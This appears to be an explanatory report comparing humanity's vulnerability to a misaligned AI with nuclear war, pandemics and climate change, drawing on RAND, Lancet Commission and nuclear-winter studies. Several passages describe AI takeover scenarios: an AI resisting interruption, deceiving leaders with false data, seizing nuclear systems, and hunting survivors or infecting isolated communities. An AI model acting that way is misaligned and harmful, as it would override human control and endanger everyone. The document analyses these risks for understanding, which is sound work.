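# How Fragile Is Human Civilisation to a Misaligned AI, Compared with the Risks Humans Pose to Themselves?

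## What does it mean to call civilisation fragile, and what is being compared?

People have had the means to kill a large part of humanity since the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons. Biotechnology has since raised the prospect of engineered pandemics, and greenhouse gas emissions are changing the climate. These risks are self-inflicted, unlike those from asteroids or volcanoes. Researchers now often add misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend. This report is about how the older dangers affect the newer one, and in particular whether humanity is easier for an AI to destroy because it can already ruin itself.

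The simplest case for "yes" is that the weapons already exist, so a capable AI would only have to set them off. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, give a modest version of this idea, arguing that even fairly narrow AI could lower the barriers to other disasters. For instance, better surveillance could weaken deterrence by exposing nuclear forces that were once safely hidden.

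Some people think nuclear arsenals matter little to the risk from AI, but they give conflicting reasons. One group thinks existing dangers such as nuclear weapons would not kill everyone. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where experts and practised forecasters estimated existential risks and argued over them, participants objected that large populations live in remote and harsh places and could survive even a nuclear or biological strike directed by an AI. AISafety.info, a website on AI risk, reports this objection in *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* and disputes it. Another group thinks a capable AI would not need the existing dangers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of AI catastrophe, holds in *agi ruin* that a sufficiently intelligent system with some channel to the outside world could build up overwhelming capabilities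 without relying on human infrastructure. The first group's reason suggests that the risk from AI is low, while MIRI's suggests that it is very high.

### The endpoints

Whether humanity is fragile depends on which outcome is meant. Four come up repeatedly in this literature, and writers often switch between them without saying so.

| Endpoint | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Global catastrophe | More than 10% of the people alive die within five years |
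| Civilisational collapse | The institutions and industry that support most people are gone; the survivors may or may not rebuild |
| Extinction | Every human dies (some forecasting surveys count fewer than 5,000 survivors as extinction) |
| Permanent disempowerment | Humans survive but lose for good their influence over the future |

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, a collapse from which humanity never recovers, or permanent human disempowerment. A global catastrophe is not necessarily existential, because the survivors may recover.

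The 10% threshold is a convention. Sundaram and Mani (2025) found that the field has no settled threshold in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, their review for the UN's disaster risk office and the International Science Council. An early and widely used definition requires 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of losses, while a 2022 proposal requires the deaths of a quarter of the world's population. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) counts several million deaths as catastrophic. The choice of threshold affects which past disasters qualify. Covid-19 killed about 7 million people by the official count and perhaps 20 million on the upper estimates, so it may meet the 10 million threshold, but even 20 million is only about 0.25% of humanity. The 1918 influenza killed 100 million people on the highest estimate, or 5.4% of those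 then alive, which is still below 10%.

Nuclear war shows how humanity can be fragile to one endpoint and robust to another. With a little over eight billion people alive, a global catastrophe means somewhat more than 800 million deaths, and a large nuclear war could plausibly cause that many. Even if the war and the famine after it killed nine people in ten, about 800 million would remain, roughly the world's population in the mid-eighteenth century. For humanity to go extinct, all of those people would have to die too, including those on remote islands and in places that were not bombed.

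*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026) gives the most careful recent treatment of these distinctions. It traces how failures involving AI might lead to each endpoint but gives no numerical estimate for any of them. It argues that global disruption does not imply collapse, and that collapse does not imply extinction. Each further step needs its own explanation of why intervention, adaptation and survival all failed. Disempowerment is separate from this scale of destruction. A large, healthy and prosperous population could permanently lose its say over the future, while a disaster that killed billions could leave survivors with a workable way to recover.

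That helps with a complaint from Benthall (2026), who questions the phrase he uses as the title of a September blog post, *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, and asks what is similarly bad to extinction. The usual answer is the other two existential endpoints, which are comparable because they are permanent. Permanence is hard to establish because, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, a society's failure to recover by some date does not prove that it never will.

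They also set out how the probabilities fit together. Let C be a civilisation-scale catastrophe in which AI plays a part, and let Q be the probability that humanity avoids every existential endpoint if C happens. Then:

P(existential catastrophe) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(existential catastrophe without C)

The last term covers the chance that people hand over control gradually, without a disaster. To use invented numbers, if C has a 10% chance and Q is 80%, the first term is 2%. Adding a 3% chance of gradual disempowerment brings the total to 5%.

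Q can mislead as a measure of how robust civilisation is. Suppose a safety measure halves the chance of C to 5%, mostly by preventing disasters that humanity would have survived anyway, and the first term falls from 2% to 1.5%. Everyone is safer, but Q drops from 80% to 70% because the remaining possible catastrophes are worse on average. For this reason, Sienicki and Sienicki warn against judging an intervention by a conditional figure like Q alone.

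### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Safety engineers usually define risk as the probability of some harm combined with its severity, the definition that *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) takes from an international standard and applies to AI. Disaster researchers go further and ask why the same event is deadly in one place and harmless in another. Benthall borrows their formula for AI:

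Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

Hazard is the probability of the damaging event. Exposure is the value of what lies in its path, and vulnerability is the share of that value the event would destroy. Suppose an earthquake has a 1% chance of striking a town in a given year, the town's buildings are worth a billion dollars, and the shaking would destroy 40% of that value. The expected loss is four million dollars a year. Stronger buildings could halve that loss without making the earthquake less likely.

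Liu and colleagues use the same three terms. They write that "a hazard is what kills us, and a vulnerability is how we die," and they use exposure to mean the points of contact between the two.

For human extinction, exposure hardly varies between dangers. It includes everyone alive and, in Benthall's fullest version, everyone who would otherwise have lived before the sun burns out. The factor at issue here is vulnerability, meaning how likely a given attack or shock is to cause a given level of harm to humanity. Researchers have begun to measure something like it for whole countries. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes indicators of a society's vulnerability to AI-related risks and of its capacity to cope and adapt. Such indicators suit harms that societies have met before in some form, but there are no past human extinctions to check them against.

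Benthall uses the formula mainly to identify the hazard. The direct hazard is the virus in the story where AI helps someone design a "supervirus", and the missiles in the story where rogue AI launches nuclear missiles. AI contributes indirectly, by making the event easier or more probable. Whether a virus could kill everyone is then a question for biologists, and AI researchers cannot settle it by testing language models. If such a virus is possible, he adds, people might invent it without AI a little later, so the world needs better public health institutions in any case.

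He is right about where the evidence has to come from. The argument about timing is weaker, since a delay of twenty years might be enough to develop the defences he wants. It also fits AI used as a tool by humans much better than it fits a misaligned AI acting for itself. AISafety.info argues in *Why would misaligned AI pose a threat that we can't deal with?* that civilisation has often adapted to shocks better than people expected, but that a powerful misaligned AI would act to stop anyone from undoing its effects. Humanity could therefore be fairly robust to a nuclear war between states but much less robust to the same war followed by an adversary that hunts the survivors. A hazard that can plan can also seek out the weakest targets, so the three factors are no longer independent and multiplying them gives only a rough guide.

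Nuclear weapons can also count as either a hazard or a vulnerability in the formula, depending on the question. They are a rival hazard when we compare AI with nuclear war, but part of humanity's vulnerability when we ask what an AI could exploit. For example, some states keep missiles ready to launch on warning of an attack, though the warning systems can be wrong. Liu and colleagues call this an intended vulnerability because governments accept the danger of accidents for the sake of deterrence.

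Liu and colleagues make an exception for hazards so large that vulnerability scarcely matters, such as a physics experiment that made the Earth's neighbourhood uninhabitable. MIRI in effect puts superhuman AI in that class. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) condenses the book by MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and its president Nate Soares, who hold that losing control is the default result of building such a system. If they are right, it makes little difference how many warheads or laboratories humans leave unsecured.

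### Attempt and success

For a misaligned AI that acts on its own, a different split is more useful:

P(catastrophe) = P(attempt) × P(success given an attempt)

An attempt is an effort by an AI to destroy or overpower humanity, with or without hatred or any other feeling. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how resisting human intervention could help a system complete its task if its objective makes no allowance for being interrupted. Success means either extinction or takeover, in which one or more AIs gain control that humans cannot reverse, whether or not many people die. The likelihood of an attempt and the likelihood of success call for different evidence. Sienicki and Sienicki note that showing a system can do something dangerous reveals little about when it would try. AISafety.info likewise lists separate survival scenarios for an AI controlled well enough that it never tries to take over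 and an AI that tries but fails partway.

Vulnerability mainly affects the chance that an attempt succeeds. How much it raises that chance depends on how likely success would be without it, and the forecasters and MIRI disagree about this. In an invented example, the chance of an attempt is 20%. If an AI with no human weapons to exploit would succeed 10% of the time, the total risk is 2%, and weapons that tripled its chance of success would raise the total to 6%. If the AI would succeed 95% of the time without them, the total risk is already 19%, and weapons could raise it to 20% at most.

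The qualification "mainly" is needed because the factors can affect each other. An AI that weighed its chances might hold back if humanity were hard to defeat, so lower vulnerability might also reduce attempts. Success depends as much on the AI's capabilities and access as on humanity's vulnerability. The split also leaves out harm that happens without any attempt. Sienicki and Sienicki separately discuss accidents, people misusing an obedient system, and the slow transfer of decisions to machines.

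Self-inflicted risks similarly divide into the chance that a war or an epidemic begins and the chance that it then reaches a given endpoint. Hardly anyone who might start a nuclear war would be trying to kill every human, including their own side. The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is evidence about how often leaders enter one, deliberately or by mistake, but not about how many people would survive it.

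### The Statement on AI Risk

The best-known comparison of AI with these older dangers is the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. Its signatories agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal ..." They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern machine learning; the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic; and Alan Robock, a climate scientist known for his work on nuclear winter.

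The statement lists AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a risk governments should attend to, but it doesn't rank the risks or give probabilities. Someone could have signed it believing AI was ten times likelier than nuclear war to end humanity, or ten times less likely. It also mentions extinction only in connection with AI, and describes pandemics and nuclear war more loosely as "societal-scale". Many readers nevertheless took it for a ranking. The Center for AI Safety encouraged that reading with the headline of its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), which put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". Engadget's *AI presents 'risk of extinction' on par with nuclear war* made a similar comparison.

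A meaningful ranking of these risks has to specify the outcome and the time period. Sundaram and Mani report, for example, that in 2020 the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe within a century at about 1 in 10 from unaligned AI and 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics. Critics call these figures subjective. The order might well differ for disasters that kill a tenth of humanity but no more.

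A ranking also needs a rule for cases that belong to two categories. A nuclear war started by a misaligned AI counts as AI risk when sorted by cause and as nuclear risk when sorted by weapon, and counting it under both overstates the total. One solution is to estimate background risk, the risk of catastrophe humanity would face if nobody ever built advanced AI. This estimate excludes a war that an AI started but still includes any war that would have happened anyway.

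## How close can humans come to destroying themselves?

The evidence is uneven on how many people nuclear war, a pandemic or climate change could kill with no AI involved. Scientists have modelled the famine after a nuclear war country by country and projected deaths from warming for decades, but nobody has a good basis for estimating the toll of an engineered pandemic.

### Nuclear war

Nine states hold about 12,000 nuclear warheads, most of them American or Russian. In the largest war that researchers usually model, the explosions themselves kill a few hundred million people. Estimates of billions of deaths depend on what happens to the food supply afterwards.

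Nuclear war threatens the food supply through the fires it starts. A nuclear explosion over a city can ignite material kilometres away, and where there is enough to burn, separate fires may merge into a firestorm, whose column of hot air carries soot upwards. Rain and settling remove soot from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, above the weather, can stay for years and dim sunlight over the whole planet. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* (Jehn, 2026), a review written for a UN scientific panel, says cooling would start within weeks of the war and reach its coldest point two to three years later. Cold, dim light and reduced rainfall would then cut harvests worldwide, including in countries that took no part in the fighting.

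Xia and colleagues (2022) published the best-known famine estimates in *Nature Food*. They put six amounts of soot into a climate model, used the results in crop and fishery models, and calculated how many people each country could still feed. Four of the six cases are shown here.

| War | Soot (million tonnes) | Direct deaths | Famine deaths by the end of the second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, 100 weapons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
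| India and Pakistan, 250 weapons | 16 | 52 million | 926 million |
| India and Pakistan, 500 larger weapons | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States and Russia, 4,400 weapons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

On these figures, a war between two regional powers could pass the 10% threshold for a global catastrophe. The largest war would leave about a billion people alive out of the 2010 world population of just under seven billion, which Xia and colleagues used as their baseline.

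Several of their assumptions raise the estimated death toll, including a halt to all international food trade and only limited adaptation. Rivers and colleagues (2024) assumed that trade would continue and that countries would quickly turn to other sources of food. They concluded that good policy could prevent many, perhaps all, of the famine deaths. Researchers have studied options such as moving crops to warmer regions, farming seaweed and growing protein in bioreactors. Jehn, who wrote his review with help from a group that promotes such foods, thinks the obstacles are trade and cooperation, since neither physics nor current technology rules out feeding everyone. But he also cites work showing that even a small nuclear war would severely disrupt trade, and notes that export bans spread from country to country in the much milder rice crisis of 2007–2008. The estimate by Rivers and colleagues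 is therefore better read as what good policy could achieve than as a forecast.

Another assumption by Xia and colleagues works in the opposite direction. They counted survivors as if each country gave a minimum ration to as many people as it could keep alive and no food to anyone else. No government could ration that efficiently, and in a real famine people would hoard and fight over food.

The size of the war is also uncertain. The US Congress ordered the most recent official assessment, the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). It points out that many older studies assumed tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, far more than states now have. Some also assumed that each side would fire its whole arsenal, when about half is more likely. The largest scenario the committee recommends for future modelling has 2,000 warheads, less than half the number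 used to produce the 5.3 billion figure.

Researchers also disagree about how much soot would rise high enough to cause a nuclear winter. Reisner and colleagues (2018), at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, simulated the fires from a small regional war and found that most of the soot stayed too low. Critics led by the climate scientist Alan Robock replied that the simulation used a thinly built suburb with too little to burn. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, notes that the dispute has followed institutional lines since the 1980s. Scientists at universities and civilian agencies mostly predict severe cooling, while those at the laboratories that design American warheads mostly doubt it. He suspects the laboratories of protecting a nuclear strategy that severe cooling would discredit. That is a reason to check their work, but outsiders have trouble doing so because,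 as Jehn says, the Los Alamos data and code are hard to obtain. The university results are also less certain than they may appear, because they come from a small number of researchers and many of the studies reuse the same climate simulations. A dozen of these papers may therefore provide much less evidence than a dozen independent studies would. Estimates of how well modern cities would burn still range from too poorly for any nuclear winter to well enough to guarantee one.

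The National Academies committee did not settle the matter. It ran no models, left out radioactive fallout, and did not say what climate each war would produce. Most of the research it reviewed agrees that the Earth would cool substantially if a great deal of soot reached the stratosphere. The committee found the most uncertainty in the fires and in how people would respond. Pugwash's *Stockholm workshop on Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) describes a June 2026 workshop where scientists discussed worst cases with a bigger drop in temperature than in the last ice age, and damage to fisheries that would make it harder to replace lost crops with fish. A UN panel will report in 2027, according to the UN disarmament office's page *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*.

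The disagreement over soot could move the death toll from hundreds of millions to billions. It matters less for the question of extinction, because even the most pessimistic of these famine estimates leaves about a billion survivors.

### Pandemics

A pandemic that infected half of humanity would have to kill one in five of those infected to kill a tenth of all people. Covid-19 killed fewer than one in a hundred of those it infected. Smallpox killed about three in ten, so a natural disease can be deadly enough, although by the twentieth century vaccination and prior infection protected much of the population from smallpox.

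Some recent forecasts deal with much smaller events. A Lancet commission on investment in health put the chance of a pandemic that kills more than 25 million people at 23% within ten years and 48% within 25 (Joi, 2024, *Halving premature deaths by 2050 is within reach, says Lancet study*). Both figures fit a constant risk of about 2.6% a year.

The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europeans in the fourteenth century. After 1492, European diseases, together with war, enslavement and hunger, may have killed nine in ten people in the Americas. These are the closest precedents for human extinction by disease, and millions survived in both cases.

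There are biological reasons for that. People vary in their resistance, and a disease spreads more slowly as it runs out of people to infect. Milder strains can also displace a very lethal one because their hosts live longer. When Australia released the myxoma virus to control its rabbits in 1950, the virus killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected, but within a few years weaker strains had become common and the rabbits were evolving resistance. Smith, Sax and Lafferty (2006), in *Evidence for the Role of Infectious Disease in Species Extinction and Endangerment*, found that disease had contributed to fewer than 4% of the plant and animal extinctions recorded since 1500.

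Isolation also helps. In 1918 the governor of American Samoa closed its harbours, and the territory recorded no influenza deaths. Neighbouring Western Samoa let an infected ship dock and lost about a fifth of its population.

Natural disease does sometimes wipe out species. A fungus that attacks the skin of amphibians has probably driven some 90 species extinct in the past half century. It infects hundreds of species, so it can persist in hardy ones while it kills off vulnerable ones. Humans have survived their own diseases for around 300,000 years, which suggests that a natural pandemic is very unlikely to kill everyone, though for nearly all that time no infection could cross the world in a day.

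That record is much weaker evidence about an engineered pandemic. Evolution favours pathogens that spread, and lethality is often a side effect. Someone designing a weapon could aim for lethality directly, or release the pathogen in many places at once. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 treaty that bans them. There is no confirmed case of anyone starting a pandemic on purpose, so there is no data for estimating how many people one would kill. Isolated people would have some protection from an engineered disease too. Most governments would have little use for a weapon that killed their own citizens, although that wouldn't deter a group that wanted everyone dead.

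Isolation might fail against "mirror life", meaning organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that all known life uses. In *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life*, Adamala and colleagues (2024) warned that mirror bacteria might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and spread through the environment without human carriers. Nobody has made mirror bacteria, and they do not want anyone to.

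### Climate change

Warming kills over decades, through heat, failed harvests, floods and the spread of disease. *The Mortality Cost of Carbon* (Bressler, 2021) projected about 83 million extra deaths by 2100 if emissions continued on a path to roughly 4°C of warming. The UN Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that current policies would lead to about 2.8°C. The projected deaths are comparable in number to those in the Second World War, but spread over eighty years, and equal to about 1% of the people now alive.

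Extreme warming could make much of the world uninhabitable, but probably not all of it. In *An Adaptability Limit to Climate Change Due to Heat Stress*, Sherwood and Huber (2010) estimated how much warming it would take before heat and humidity stopped a resting person in the shade from cooling down. Some regions would start to cross that limit at about 7°C of global warming, and most of the places where people now live would cross it at 11 or 12°C. Later experiments on volunteers suggest that the human limit is a few degrees lower than they assumed, so conditions would become deadly with less warming. Even so, high latitudes and mountains would stay habitable. Human emissions appear unable to cause a runaway greenhouse effect like the one that probably dried out Venus.

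People would also have time to move and change what they grow, which they would not have in a sudden nuclear winter. The greater danger may be indirect. Jehn lists research suggesting that climate change will raise the risk of nuclear war, and a world short of food would cope worse with a pandemic.

### The Lancet Commission

In October 2026, the Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health published an attempt to put all these dangers on one scale. It identified 17 threats for 2025 to 2100 and judged that two of them, nuclear conflict and the malicious use of AI, had "extinction potential".

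For each threat, the Commission modelled a best and a worst plausible future and measured the gap between them in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), as a guide to how much good policy could achieve. One DALY is a year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death, and Covid-19 caused about 500 million of them. Europa Press' *Las 17 amenazas catastróficas que decidirán la salud humana antes de 2100* (2026) reports that preventing nuclear conflict could avoid about 133 million deaths and 9.35 billion DALYs, while reducing the risk from malicious AI could avoid 10.4 billion DALYs. Holding warming to 1.8°C instead of 4.4°C would avoid 1.89 billion, though this leaves out harms that are harder to measure, such as drought and displacement. The figure for obesity is higher than any of these, at 23.1 billion.

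The Commission weighted its nuclear figure of 133 million deaths by probability, so it is not the death toll of any particular war. A 10% chance of a war that killed 1.33 billion people would give the same figure as a 2% chance of one that killed 6.65 billion, so the average does not distinguish a global catastrophe from near-extinction. Obesity ranks above nuclear war under this weighting because it is certain to keep killing people, while a nuclear war may never happen.

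For the extinction label, the Commission relied instead on expert opinion and on odds from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, because there is no past extinction to model, as Anderson (2026) explains in *Is The World Ending?*. The possible outcomes of nuclear conflict run from no deaths, if no war occurs, to extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors. The Commission left out asteroids and supervolcanoes as too improbable this century. It also omitted mirror life, which it thought too early to quantify, according to Dockrill (2026) in *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity*. The extinction label therefore reflects forecasters' view that the chance is above zero, rather than the discovery of a new way for nuclear war to kill everyone.

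Its AI category mostly covers human misuse, such as using AI to make biological weapons or wreck financial systems. But it also includes some misalignment risk. *Human extinction 'now possible' doctors warn* (Cribb, 2026) quotes a passage in which the Commission adds a "final pathway", the loss of control over an unaligned artificial general intelligence. The 10.4 billion DALYs therefore can't be used as an estimate for misuse or misalignment alone. The list of 17 also has no separate entry for pandemics that people engineer without AI, since its pandemic entry covers only natural ones.

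### What would keep some people alive

Many analysts accept that a nuclear war could kill billions but think extinction very unlikely. Luke Oman, an atmospheric scientist who worked with Robock on a 2007 study of nuclear winter, estimated in a 2012 interview that the chance of 150 million tonnes of soot killing everyone was between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. Those odds are above zero, so they are strictly consistent with the Commission's phrase "extinction potential", but the phrase gives readers little idea of how low someone who helped build the models thinks they are.

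He is confident mainly because people live almost everywhere. Most of the likely targets are in the Northern Hemisphere, and the surrounding ocean would soften the cooling in places such as New Zealand. *Island refuges for surviving nuclear winter and other abrupt sunlight-reducing catastrophes* (Boyd and Wilson, 2023) compared how well island countries could feed themselves in such conditions, and Australia and New Zealand were among the strongest. Australia normally grows far more food than its people eat, so it could lose much of its harvest and still feed them.

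Stored food would last a small population much longer than a large one. Jehn cites an estimate that the world holds about nine months' worth of food. If everyone were still alive, it would run out well before the coldest years. If only a tenth of the population remained, it could in principle last seven and a half years. Much of it would spoil, burn or be in the wrong place, but even a fraction would be enough for scattered groups to get through the worst of the cold.

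A common rule of thumb in conservation biology is that a population needs about 50 breeding individuals to avoid serious inbreeding in the short term and 500 to keep enough genetic variety in the long term. Human history suggests that small groups can do well. Whyte, Marshall and Chambers (2005), in *Human Evolution in Polynesia*, estimated from genetic evidence that the Māori population of New Zealand descends from between 170 and 230 founding women. Those settlers brought the skills and crops they needed, which the survivors of a nuclear war might lack. Still, a catastrophe that killed 99.9% of people would leave about eight million. To cause extinction, it would have to keep killing people in nearly every refuge, or leave groups too small to last and too far apart to find one another.

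### When one failure causes the next

Most people depend on electricity, fuel, fertiliser, medicine and working banks, and each of these depends on the others. The case for a surviving remnant considers only the need for food and warmth. Manheim (2020), in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, argues that this kind of complexity is itself a source of catastrophic and perhaps existential risk. He starts from Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world" hypothesis, which holds that some future invention may make devastation almost certain unless societies change how they govern themselves. Bostrom focused mainly on dangerous discoveries, such as a weapon anyone could build at home. Manheim suggests that even without such a discovery, technological progress could make societies steadily more fragile until a combination of ordinary failures brings them down.

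Researchers studying nuclear war have found several plausible chains of this sort. Jehn cites a 2026 study in which frost reaches deeper into the ground after a nuclear war and disrupts drinking water across much of the Northern Hemisphere. Another study found that losing fertiliser, pesticides and similar supplies could cut farm output by up to 70%, and part of that loss would add to the losses from cold. The famine models leave out most such effects. Even the best-placed islands depend on other countries. New Zealand, for example, imports its refined fuel and most of its medicines.

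The National Academies add that global connections could help recovery as well as spread the damage, because undamaged regions can send aid. Societies have also recovered from large shocks. Germany and Japan lost much of their industry in the Second World War and were richer than ever within about fifteen years, though they had intact countries to trade with and substantial American aid.

Manheim's argument is stronger for civilisational collapse than for extinction. A cascade does most harm to the people who rely most on the systems that fail. A city of ten million cannot last long without power and deliveries, but a village that grows its own food and draws its own water loses much less, and there are still hundreds of millions of small farmers. The cascade would kill them too only if something else ruined their land or reached them with violence or disease. Collapse could still be permanent.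 The survivors would lack the factories and specialists that an industrial economy needs, and earlier generations have already burned the most accessible coal and oil. No industrial civilisation has ever had to rebuild, so nobody knows whether the survivors could.

### Does survival since 1945 show that humanity is robust?

People have lived with nuclear weapons for 81 years and fought only one nuclear war, but the history of false alarms suggests that the danger was greater than that record might imply. Cribb quotes the Lancet Commission as counting 22 accidents with nuclear weapons and 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010.

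On 9 November 1979, screens at the American air defence headquarters in Colorado showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Commanders alerted missile crews and sent up fighter aircraft. Within minutes, officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no sign of missiles. Data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system.

On 26 September 1983, at a time of very high tension, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had little time and no quick way to check. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for rocket launches. Petrov had no authority to launch anything himself, so it's hard to say how close the world came to war, but if he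 had reported a real attack, the warning would have gone to leaders who were seriously worried about an American first strike.

The world may have survived such incidents because the safeguards work or because it was lucky, and the numbers are consistent with either. If each of the 21 close calls had a 2% chance of turning into war, the chance of avoiding war in all of them would be about 65%. At 10% each, it would be about 11%, which is unlikely but far from impossible.

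A subtler objection is that the record is biased, because only survivors can look back on it. If a catastrophe had killed everyone, nobody would be around to count it. This is an observer selection effect, and Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, show how it could lead people to underestimate a risk. Let p be the probability that a certain catastrophe has happened by now, and s the probability that observers survive it. Among all the possible histories that still contain observers, the share in which the catastrophe happened is:

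ps / (1 − p + ps)

A catastrophe that has a 50% chance of happening, and a 10% chance of leaving observers when it does, appears in about 9% of the histories that have observers. People who judged the risk by their own past would therefore tend to greatly underestimate it.

The result depends heavily on s. If the catastrophe leaves observers 80% of the time, it appears in 44% of the surviving histories, close to the true figure. Nuclear war would probably leave observers at least that often, since many people survive even in the worst famine models. A world that had fought one in 1983 would very likely still have historians who knew about it. So the absence of a nuclear war since 1945 is mostly real evidence about the risk, and the selection effect matters much more for dangers that would leave nobody alive.

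Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, goes further and denies that the effect biases estimates from the historical record even for those dangers. On this view, survival is evidence about the level of risk. Philosophers have long used the example of a prisoner who survives a firing squad. He could never have observed his own death, but he still has good reason to suspect that the marksmen meant to miss. Similarly, suppose the yearly risk of extinction since 1945 was either 1% or 0.1%, and that the two seemed equally likely at the start. Humanity would survive 80 years about 45% of the time at the higher risk and 92% at the lower one. Having survived, people should now think the lower figure about twice as likely as the higher.

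Thomas's side seems to have the stronger argument, though some philosophers still hold that an observation can't count as evidence if everyone was bound to make it. But two to one is not much reassurance from eighty years of history. The only nuclear war so far is also a poor guide to surviving a large one, because only one side used nuclear weapons, and it dropped just two bombs, each smaller than most of the warheads now in service.

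## Could an AI use nuclear weapons, pathogens or the climate to kill everyone?

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025 by RAND Corporation researchers Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, is one of the few detailed public attempts to answer this question. RAND is an American research organisation best known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy. Vermeer, a physical scientist, described the project for general readers in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American.

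The team started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They thought humans were too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed for an AI to wipe out with any tool it might obtain. They then tried to disprove the hypothesis, which would have taken only one convincing scenario. Failing to find one might only mean that they had overlooked it.

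They asked whether an AI could kill everyone, but did not consider whether one would try. They counted only complete extinction, so a war that killed seven billion people would not have disproved their hypothesis. Neither would an AI takeover that left most people alive, which might require far fewer deaths.

The word "conclusively" also sets a high bar. A scenario with a one in five chance of killing everyone would be alarming but would not meet it. The team judged plausibility instead of estimating probabilities, partly because they doubted that forecasts of AI extinction risk, which often fall between 0 and 10% by 2100, were much use to policymakers. Their study is therefore more useful for identifying physical obstacles to extinction than for estimating its odds.

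### Nuclear weapons

RAND considered three ways that AI might lead to nuclear war, according to extracts in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). A government might deliberately give AI a part in launch decisions, an AI might deceive decision-makers with persuasive messages or false technical data, or an AI might gain control of nuclear systems without permission. ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) reports RAND's view that strict safeguards prevent AI from causing the use of nuclear weapons "at present", but that this could change if AI were given a part in launch decisions or took control without permission.

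Vermeer expects survivors even if the safeguards fail completely. Even if an AI could launch all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, only about a third of which are deployed, people would be too scattered to target directly. India alone has about 600,000 inhabited villages, or fifty for every warhead in the world. Vermeer adds that there are too few warheads to contaminate all the usable farmland, and that the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs.

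The asteroid comparison is weaker than it sounds. Vermeer is right about the quantities, since estimates of the soot from that impact range from a few times to about a hundred times the 150 million tonnes in the worst famine model. But the impact killed nearly every land animal heavier than about 25 kilograms, and a much smaller disaster might still kill animals the size of humans. People have a better chance than the dinosaurs did because they can store food, make clothes and heat their homes. The case that some people would survive depends on the evidence about food and refuges, most of which supports RAND.

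The famine models assume an ordinary war between states, though, which leaves most of the Southern Hemisphere unbombed. An AI that wanted everyone dead would have no reason to spare southern countries such as New Zealand. Survivors would lose the advantage of these unbombed refuges, one of their main ones, but they would still be spread across far more places than there are warheads.

Dockrill reports that the Lancet Commission labelled nuclear conflict as having "extinction potential" despite a low probability. RAND asked whether extinction was a plausible result, so its conclusion need not contradict the Commission's label.

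RAND's conclusion about nuclear weapons is therefore based on both the safeguards and the limited explosive power of existing warheads. The argument from safeguards is likely to weaken as AI improves, because a more capable AI might get past safeguards that would stop today's systems. It still could not get more explosive power out of the same warheads.

### Pathogens

Vermeer writes in Scientific American that his team considered pandemics a plausible extinction threat. The RAND report is more guarded. In it, the team could not determine whether an AI-assisted pandemic was a likely extinction risk, but wrote that "we cannot rule out the possibility".

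The arithmetic shows why they hesitated. Suppose a disease infected all eight billion people and killed 99.99% of them, so that one person in 10,000 survived:

8,000,000,000 × 0.0001 = 800,000

Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. If that means 4,000, the disease would leave 200 times as many survivors as needed. To leave only 4,000, it would have to kill all but one person in two million, a lethality of 99.99995%.

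The 800,000 survivors would be scattered, however. New Zealand would have about 500 and Iceland about 40. A town of 10,000 would have one on average, who would probably have to leave to find anyone else. Many of these people would die of hunger, injury or ordinary illness in the first few years. But for humanity to survive, only one in 200 of them would have to live through this period, as long as enough of them ended up in the same place.

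The calculation also assumes that the disease reaches everyone. If it infects a share *a* of a population *N* and kills a share *f* of those infected, the number of survivors is:

*N* × (1 − *af*)

A disease that killed everyone it infected but missed one person in a thousand would leave eight million people alive. That is ten times as many as would survive a disease that infected everyone and killed 99.99% of them. Once a disease is this deadly, making it deadlier matters less than reaching the last uninfected people.

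RAND came to the same conclusion without the formula. The team thought that someone could probably design a pathogen with nearly 100% lethality, and that an AI could help spread it rapidly around the world. The main obstacle was that communities would isolate themselves once they realised what was happening. An AI would have to infect those communities or kill them by other means.

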